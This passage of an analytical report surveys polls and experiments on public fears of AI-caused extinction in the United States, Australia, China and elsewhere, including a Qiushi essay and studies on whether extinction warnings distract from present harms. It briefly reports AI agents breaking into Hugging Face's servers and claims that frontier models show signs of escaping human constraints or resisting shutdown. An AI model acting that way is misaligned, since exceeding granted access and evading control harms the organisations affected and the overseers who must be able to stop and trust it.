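Other changes made little difference. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had asked about extinction straight after questions on AI overtaking human intelligence and on a pause in development, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought this had primed people to worry. YouGov moved those questions, added the other causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, but the share who were concerned was still 46%.

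YouGov also gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with only the supporters' argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. About 330 people saw each version, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Adding an argument to a question therefore seems to matter much less than changing what the question measures.

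In the same month as YouGov's poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. The 4% is far below YouGov's 46%, but Rethink Priorities' question recorded only each person's first choice. The 4% is also more than three years old, so it would be wrong to quote it as what Americans think now.

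Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov set no time limit and got 44%, although its answer scale was also different.

How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm than good. About two months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48% expecting more good and 31% expecting more harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines. This is plausible, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options and recruited people from an online survey site, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

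### A danger that few voters put first

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% chose AI. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not choose AI.

That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. They make up about a third of the 6% who ranked AI highly, which is close to the 27% of all voters who thought extinction likely. The numbers are small, and rounding could change them a good deal, but they suggest that most people who vote on AI do so for some other reason, such as jobs.

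Jain's title says that the 25% "don't care", which overstates the result, since some of them may have ranked AI third. In a conversation about the poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see its effects in their own lives. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI.

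Rethink Priorities found something similar in 2023 when it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, and this expectation predicted worry better than a belief in extinction did. Rethink Priorities suggests that job loss is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may feel they can do something about job loss.

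Helplessness may also keep AI off the list, since people have little reason to vote on something they think nobody can change. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he expected driverless lorries to run on his local motorway around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, also thought AI would keep advancing by itself once "you get that ball rolling", but the speed didn't bother her. Both picture AI much as Noonan does, though only Theusch was worried. These polls didn't measure how many other Americans feel as either of them does.

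The Argument's poll came before the events of the summer and autumn, and AI probably matters to more voters now. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the Quinnipiac poll, says AI became a key issue in the midterm elections. But it attributes this to data centres and fear for jobs, so extinction need not have become an important issue too.

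### Human misuse and autonomous machines

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. Most Americans in the CBS News poll worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that wasn't their biggest worry either.

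Only 33% of adults fear autonomous agents more than human misuse, so at least 40% are concerned about human survival but don't see agents as the greater threat. That is over half of the 73% who are concerned. Many of them may be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus or a government with a new weapon. Newspapers that illustrate the 73% figure with a robot are probably misrepresenting what most of the concerned group fears.

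The conflict story is therefore not Americans' main fear about AI, though 33% of adults is still a large share. Some of that group may not believe in hostile machines but fear the harm MIRI warns about, which requires no hostility. The choice is also somewhat artificial, because a criminal setting an autonomous agent loose on a hospital could fit more than one answer.

Theusch brought up *The Terminator* himself and said people relate to it, but his main concern was losing his job. A familiar film gives people an easy way to talk about AI, and they may mention it without expecting anything like it to happen.

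Most people's immediate worries about AI concern privacy and jobs rather than being killed by it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps, while 56% thought it hurts American job creation and 21% thought it helps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* asked voters to choose between concerns about economic disruption and about AI falling out of human control, and they leaned toward economic disruption.

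When people don't have to choose, they want the government both to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about equal shares of adults said each should be a priority. So a politician who talks only about jobs, or only about extinction, leaves out something most voters say is very important.

### Stop, slow down or continue

When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48% favoured a pause while 31% wanted to continue.

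Depending on the poll, three in ten Americans or nearly half appear to want to halt AI. The results probably differ because only some polls offered a middle option. Many people who would like AI companies to slow down will choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on, but not if they are offered something milder. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Together, the polls suggest that a large majority wants slower development and a large minority wants a complete stop.

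In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Opinion was much the same before the September warnings. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, so its 63% is not directly comparable with AP-NORC's 64%. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, the figure was 71%.

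Many Americans have wanted AI development to slow for several years. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a poll digest by an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites an August 2023 survey in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that development needed to slow. An advocacy group has reason to choose polls that suit it, but independent pollsters got similar figures.

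Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is a weaker test of support than it looks, because 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and to them slower development is a benefit.

A better test would mention a downside respondents care about, such as falling behind China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and 81% said safety should come before innovation, but Claims Journal notes that the results don't show how people rank China against safety. The AP-NORC poll offers some evidence on this ranking. Slightly less than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to focus on competing with China, while about eight in ten said the same about human control, though respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

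### Trust in company leaders

Most American adults have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% trusted them a lot, 21% somewhat, 29% not much and 45% not at all. Similarly, 82% of voters in 2023 did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen's digest.

Yet about half of the adults in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful. Unless the two polls reached very different people, at least a quarter of Americans must think these executives are sincere but can't be trusted.

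That combination makes sense, because someone who builds a thing he sincerely thinks could kill everyone is not an obvious person to trust with it. Critics who treat the warnings as a sales pitch, as O'Sullivan and Ball largely do, have persuaded only about one American in four. But belief in the warnings helps the companies less than one might expect, because most Americans conclude that someone other than the companies should set the rules, not that careful companies should build AI first.

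Americans don't have much faith in politicians on this issue. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how President Trump, who opposes slowing development, has dealt with AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in early October, most voters thought that neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

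### Party, age and experience with AI

Fear of extinction is fairly similar in the two parties by the standards of politically charged subjects in the United States. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain."

The parties differ more on what to do, though more voters on both sides wanted to pause than to continue. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, and Landymore adds that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to continue.

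The partisan gap over the speed of AI development may be growing. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll at the end of September, about three quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. By then Trump had dismissed the warnings and argued that slowing down would help China, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, the two organisations used different methods, so their polls don't establish that the gap has grown.

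Younger people are generally more worried. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. They were also more likely to think extinction of any kind was close, so part of the difference has little to do with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, the youngest adults were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, however, adults under 45 were slightly more likely than older people to say the pace was about right.

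In two polls, people more familiar with AI were more concerned about it, though this pattern depends on the question asked. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In March 2026, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier of its two polls that year.

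But heavy users also expect more good from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% of them expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative, compared with 9% and 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. LEAP's experts were also more hopeful than the public and more likely to expect a serious accident. Perhaps frequent users, like the experts, think AI is more powerful and so expect it to do both more good and more harm. Age could explain part of the pattern in 2023, because younger people use AI more, but it can't explain heavy users' hopefulness, because younger people are more pessimistic.

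### Whether opinion moved after the warnings of September

Most of the alarming figures come from September, and the warnings may have contributed to them. The only way to test this is to compare answers to the same question over time, and several pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI more than once.

| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
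| Oppose an AI data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March 2026 | 72% in September 2026 |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | 42% in February and March 2026 | 39% in June and July 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65% in February and March 2026 | 68% in June and July 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in June and July 2026 |
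| Concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023 | 37% in March 2025 |

Quinnipiac's question about harm is the best evidence because it was asked both before and after the warnings. The share expecting more harm than good rose eleven points in the year to March 2026, reaching 55%. The later fall to 53% is well within the margin of error. So the public turned against AI well before September, and a month of frightening headlines did not make its general view more negative.

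Annenberg's two surveys also found little change in opinion on AI regulation or on AI's effect on the country, though both ended before September. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the surveys are unusually good for measuring change because 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 people in each took part in both. But opposition to local data centres rose by twelve points in four months. Opinion may have moved more on data centres because they affect people's electricity bills and the local landscape.

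Some people became more hopeful about AI's effect on the country and others less so, but the totals stayed stable because these changes roughly cancelled out. Individual answers were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. An opinion that people revise within a few months could also shift in one direction in response to an event.

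People who are pessimistic about AI are more likely to want regulation, but many optimists want it too. In its first 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of people who expected AI's effect to be very positive thought the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative.

Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' attitudes changed the most. But the Foundation for American Innovation found that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people can become less worried about AI and also like it less, especially as the novelty wears off.

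It is harder to tell whether fear of *extinction* rose in September, because none of these pollsters asked the same extinction question before and after the warnings. YouGov's figure had fallen to 37% by March 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it is unlikely to have understated the figure. Quinnipiac's figure a year and a half later was 73%, about twice as high.

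Some of that difference comes from the wording, since "could potentially threaten human survival" is a much weaker claim than causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also uses live telephone interviewers, while YouGov's respondents answer online, and people may give a stranger on the phone a more responsible-sounding answer. But a real increase is also plausible. Between the two polls, AI became far more capable, AI agents broke into another company's servers, and the people in charge of the technology said publicly that it was moving too fast.

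The 73% may mostly measure general unease about AI. In March, before any of the September warnings, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning survival, and found 38% very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. In September, 38% were very concerned about a threat to human survival and 35% somewhat concerned. Since the same share were very concerned in both polls, many people may well have been giving their overall feeling about AI each time, though the samples were different and the match could be a coincidence. Quinnipiac could find out by asking both questions in the same poll, along with one about asteroids for comparison.

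## Public attitudes outside the United States

People in most countries are uneasy about AI, and Americans are among the most uneasy. Pollsters know far less about how many people outside the United States believe that AI could end humanity, because most international surveys don't include that question.

### Concern and excitement in 25 countries

According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (October 2025), a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Because these are medians across countries, each country counts equally regardless of its population.

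About half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI. Only Italy had as high a share, though Australia, Brazil and Greece came close. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country, and in 15 of the 25 countries the largest group was equally concerned and excited.

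In most of these countries, older people were more likely to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. The gap in the United States was smaller but in the same direction. Yet when YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about AI ending the human race, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. General concern and fear of extinction can therefore be strongest in different age groups, so Pew's figures are a poor guide to how many people in each country fear extinction.

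In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned about AI. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pew Research Center also found that people generally trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China.

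### What people in seven countries want from regulation

A person can worry about AI without wanting the government to act on it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked people directly about regulation. The survey firm Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. It recruited them from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

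Respondents first rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

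| Country | Average support for regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
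| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No significant preference | International |

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. That 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two questions. This is a better test than Quinnipiac's question about safety standards because people had to give up innovation, which many of them want, to choose safety. But the preference was not overwhelming. People also chose whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as its purpose. The order was random, so this doesn't bias the comparison.

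Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society". People who leaned toward risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who leaned toward opportunity, after adjusting for country, age, education and other factors. For comparison, the gap between the most and least supportive countries was 0.82 points. People who leaned toward risk also preferred safety to innovation by a wider margin.

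However, people who chose the exact midpoint between opportunity and risk supported regulation slightly less than those who saw an opportunity, perhaps because many of them had no firm opinion on either question. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether seeing AI as risky makes people want regulation. Both could come from a general distrust of new technology.

People who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation, and Pew found that better-informed people are often more excited about AI. Similarly, many Americans expect good things from AI and still want the government to do more.

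Concern about AI does not reliably predict which policies people prefer. About half of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, one of the highest figures among the countries surveyed, yet Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private firms where the state is less able to govern complicated technology. Indians were among the least concerned in Pew's survey and the least supportive of regulation in this one, which makes it more likely that they really are more relaxed about AI.

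The Indian results are among the least reliable. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, compared with 39% overall. The sample also included few people with little schooling, so the survey firm gave some respondents up to 17 times the average weight. Leaving out everyone who failed the test barely changed the overall results, but a few heavily weighted respondents still had a large influence on India's.

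Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between political ideology and support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support did vary with political alignment in Germany, based on a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. The findings may differ because Lundgren and Tallberg used opinions on economic questions such as income equality, while Cremaschi and colleagues used the party that people intended to vote for. Voters may adopt a party's view of AI laws without having a consistent left-wing or right-wing position on them.

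### Asking about extinction directly

Some of the most direct evidence from outside the United States comes from Australia. In October 2025, the polling firm Roy Morgan asked Australians by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and one in four said yes. B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves* reports that an earlier Roy Morgan poll found one in five.

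If the question is taken literally, anyone who puts the chance at even 1% should answer yes. The other 75% are unlikely to have all put it at zero, so many of them probably took "a risk" to mean a serious one. On that reading, the 25% is close to the 27% of American voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely, although The Argument's question had no time limit.

Researchers at the University of Queensland run a regular Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. In early 2024, about a third of its 1,141 Australian respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. They judged AI the third most likely cause of extinction, after nuclear war and climate change. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had found that 22% of Americans gave a similar answer about the next fifty years. The surveys were nine months apart,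 so the difference may reflect the date as much as the country, but Australians don't seem less worried than Americans about extinction.

General unease about AI is much more common than belief that it poses an existential threat. In 2026, 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is about two and a half times Roy Morgan's figure for belief in an existential threat.

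In the latest Queensland survey, 94% of 933 people said they expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, adds that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing would increase their trust in AI. These results show that people want AI to be safe, but they don't measure how dangerous people think it is. Few people would tell a pollster that they want AI to be less safe than commercial aviation, particularly when the question mentions no trade-off.

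In Britain, the *Scary Robots* survey covered the prospect of AI becoming more powerful than humans, which is closer to existential risk than what either international survey covered. But respondents could dislike that prospect without expecting it to kill anyone, and their answers are too old to show how many Britons now fear extinction.

The German telephone survey asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". This is closer than Pew's question to the researchers' worry about loss of control, but it is still ambiguous. One person might think of a machine that resists being switched off, and another of fake videos that no government can stop.

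Apart from a project that tested warnings about AI in five countries, pollsters have published little data for comparing countries on the belief that AI could cause human extinction. The largest gaps are in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and most of Asia, including India and China. Pew covered countries in all of these regions, but asked about daily life rather than extinction.

### China's public and the Communist Party's journal

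Pew did not survey China, so Lundgren and Tallberg's data from 2,036 Chinese respondents are especially useful. These respondents supported regulating AI more than those in the other six countries, but had no statistically clear preference for safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg think this may reflect a wish for technology-driven growth. That would fit the common view that the Chinese are optimistic about AI, although the lack of a clear preference for safety is only indirect evidence of optimism.

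The Chinese sample was far from representative. The highest education group made up 46% of respondents, and at least a third after weighting, whereas China's 2020 census found that about 15% of the population had been to college. Support for regulation rose with both education and income. After controlling for these and other differences, Chinese support was about 0.3 points below British support, so China's first place in the table is partly due to who answered the survey.

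The same problem affects the Chinese result on safety and innovation. Across all seven countries, well-educated professionals with high incomes cared less about putting safety first and more about having the government in charge, and the Chinese sample differed from most of the others in the same way. Chinese opinion may be distinctive, or the survey may have reached the kind of people who hold these views everywhere. Respondents in a one-party state may also hesitate to tell a stranger anything that departs from official policy. Chinese answers on regulation varied less than those from any other country, which could reflect real agreement or caution.

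Official opinion is easier to find. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (2026), who warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

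According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers took the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. "Explosion" seems more likely, because the author had already described advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves. The words about human survival are clear under either reading.

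The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay. It follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and 青原 gives far more space to inequality between countries and to geopolitical rivalry. 青原 wants firm safety limits and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not call for slower development. The essay ends with a choice between passively suffering the impact of the technological revolution and riding its wave. This is an optimistic use of tidal-wave framing, since 青原 is confident that people can ride the wave.

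The essay may express only the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs notes, but it was deliberate. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the sentence about human survival word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), which reprints the essay's account of the dangers without its remedies. In July the website had also carried *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026), a commentary on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. 钟言 compares the agents to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. 钟言 also says that AI has no malice and that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but rejects giving up on AI development.

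The Chinese government's AI safety framework similarly warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Yet *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September Beijing dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering". Thorbecke writes that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government can accept that AI might escape control and still suspect a rival's motives for proposing a slowdown.

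The *Qiushi* essay shows what senior Party editors were willing to print, so it is useful evidence of official opinion, but it doesn't show that ordinary Chinese people fear extinction. The survey measured only public opinion, eleven months before the essay appeared, and did not mention extinction. Together, these sources do not establish that China's leaders are alarmed while its public is calm.

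青原 calls for a global framework for regulating AI, built through the United Nations and a new AI organisation in Shanghai, with each country free to choose its own model of regulation. The Chinese respondents, however, preferred national rules to international ones. Their preference was clearest for AI in warfare, the area where people in most of the other countries most favoured international rules.

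## Experiments on how warnings of catastrophe change people's minds

Researchers test the effect of a warning by giving different texts to randomly assigned groups and then asking everyone the same questions. Any difference between the groups comes from the texts or from chance, whereas a change in polls after a warning could also come from other events. Only a few experiments have tested warnings about superhuman AI. They suggest that such warnings make people slightly more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about the harm AI does now. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings lead people to act or to give up.

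### The claim that extinction is a distraction

In June 2023, soon after AI scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. It did not want these fears to distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

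*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks one version of this claim into two steps: talk of extinction creates hype about AI and attracts investment, and the hype then draws attention away from people AI already harms. Both steps are open to doubt. The order of events may be the reverse, with ChatGPT causing the investment and the investment then causing the fear of extinction. And more investment in AI doesn't necessarily mean less concern for present harms, since companies worry a good deal about those that damage their brands.

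A simpler, psychological version is that people can only worry so much, so those who start to fear extinction will care less about biased software or fake videos. It is easy to test, because it predicts that a person who has just read about extinction will rate present harms as less serious.

### What five headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi tested that prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 different people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

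Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

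Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up an outcome's probability with its severity, so they added separate questions about how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group.

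| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
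| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

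The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, a rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and nobody else changing. But these people had read only five headlines, once, and many had presumably come across the idea before.

Six of the seven differences for present harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May in how serious people thought present harms would be. It just misses the usual threshold for significance after the adjustment, but it is plausible, since a biased hiring program may well seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

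The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and people rated every statement instead of one of each kind chosen at random. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for the June result, so a fall of 0.42 among those participants is very unlikely. Half the people in the May experiment were British, and Britons may react differently, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

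The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. This fits the surveys in which researchers and the public ranked misinformation or jobs above extinction. More strangely, participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as the impact of present harms, which can't be right if the catastrophe is extinction. Perhaps they rated everything so high that the scale left no room to rate catastrophe higher, or perhaps they found it hard to imagine the impact of something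 they didn't expect.

### Worry and a legislature's time

Participants in these experiments could rate every danger highly, but a legislature can't give every danger high priority because its time and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this objection. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

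Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After warnings of extinction, it holds fourteen, six of them about extinction. Hearings on present harms have fallen from ten to eight, though the committee's members may be just as worried about biased software as before. If the committee had held eighteen hearings, with the same six on extinction, hearings on present harms would have risen to twelve. Whether the warnings distract a legislature from present harms therefore depends on how much they increase the total time it spends on AI, which surveys of individuals cannot measure.

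AI's present harms continued to receive attention in 2023, when warnings of extinction first became front-page news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very capable models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights that year. On 1 November, ten large American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias, and for several well-known critics of these harms, rose after the warnings that spring.

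The British government's summit on AI safety that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about subjects related to catastrophe, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, as long as they do deal with those harms.

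This evidence is weak. Interest in all AI topics grew after the release of ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of extinction. But that talk did not push bias and fraud out of American policy in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists behind the idea of AI as a normal technology, once argued that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, but has since said publicly that he was mistaken. He thinks the argument fails for policy as well as for individual opinion, because campaigners on the two kinds of risk have often helped each other's causes despite being unwilling to work together.

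### Messages that people say would move them

Some people who fear a catastrophe complain instead that warnings of extinction don't get anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and are open about wanting to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, want laws that reduce it, and ask which message will create the political demand for those laws.

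Researchers have proposed three psychological barriers to warnings of extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover because nobody has experienced one.

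The first barrier is the least convincing. It rests on terror management theory, a psychological account of how people cope with knowing that they will die. When about twenty laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, they found little sign of the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against this barrier. They say the public took extraordinary interest in news of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and those stories are about death. They also mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They explain that the film succeeded because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good defence of the third barrier, but if people turned away from reminders of death, the film should have failed anyway.

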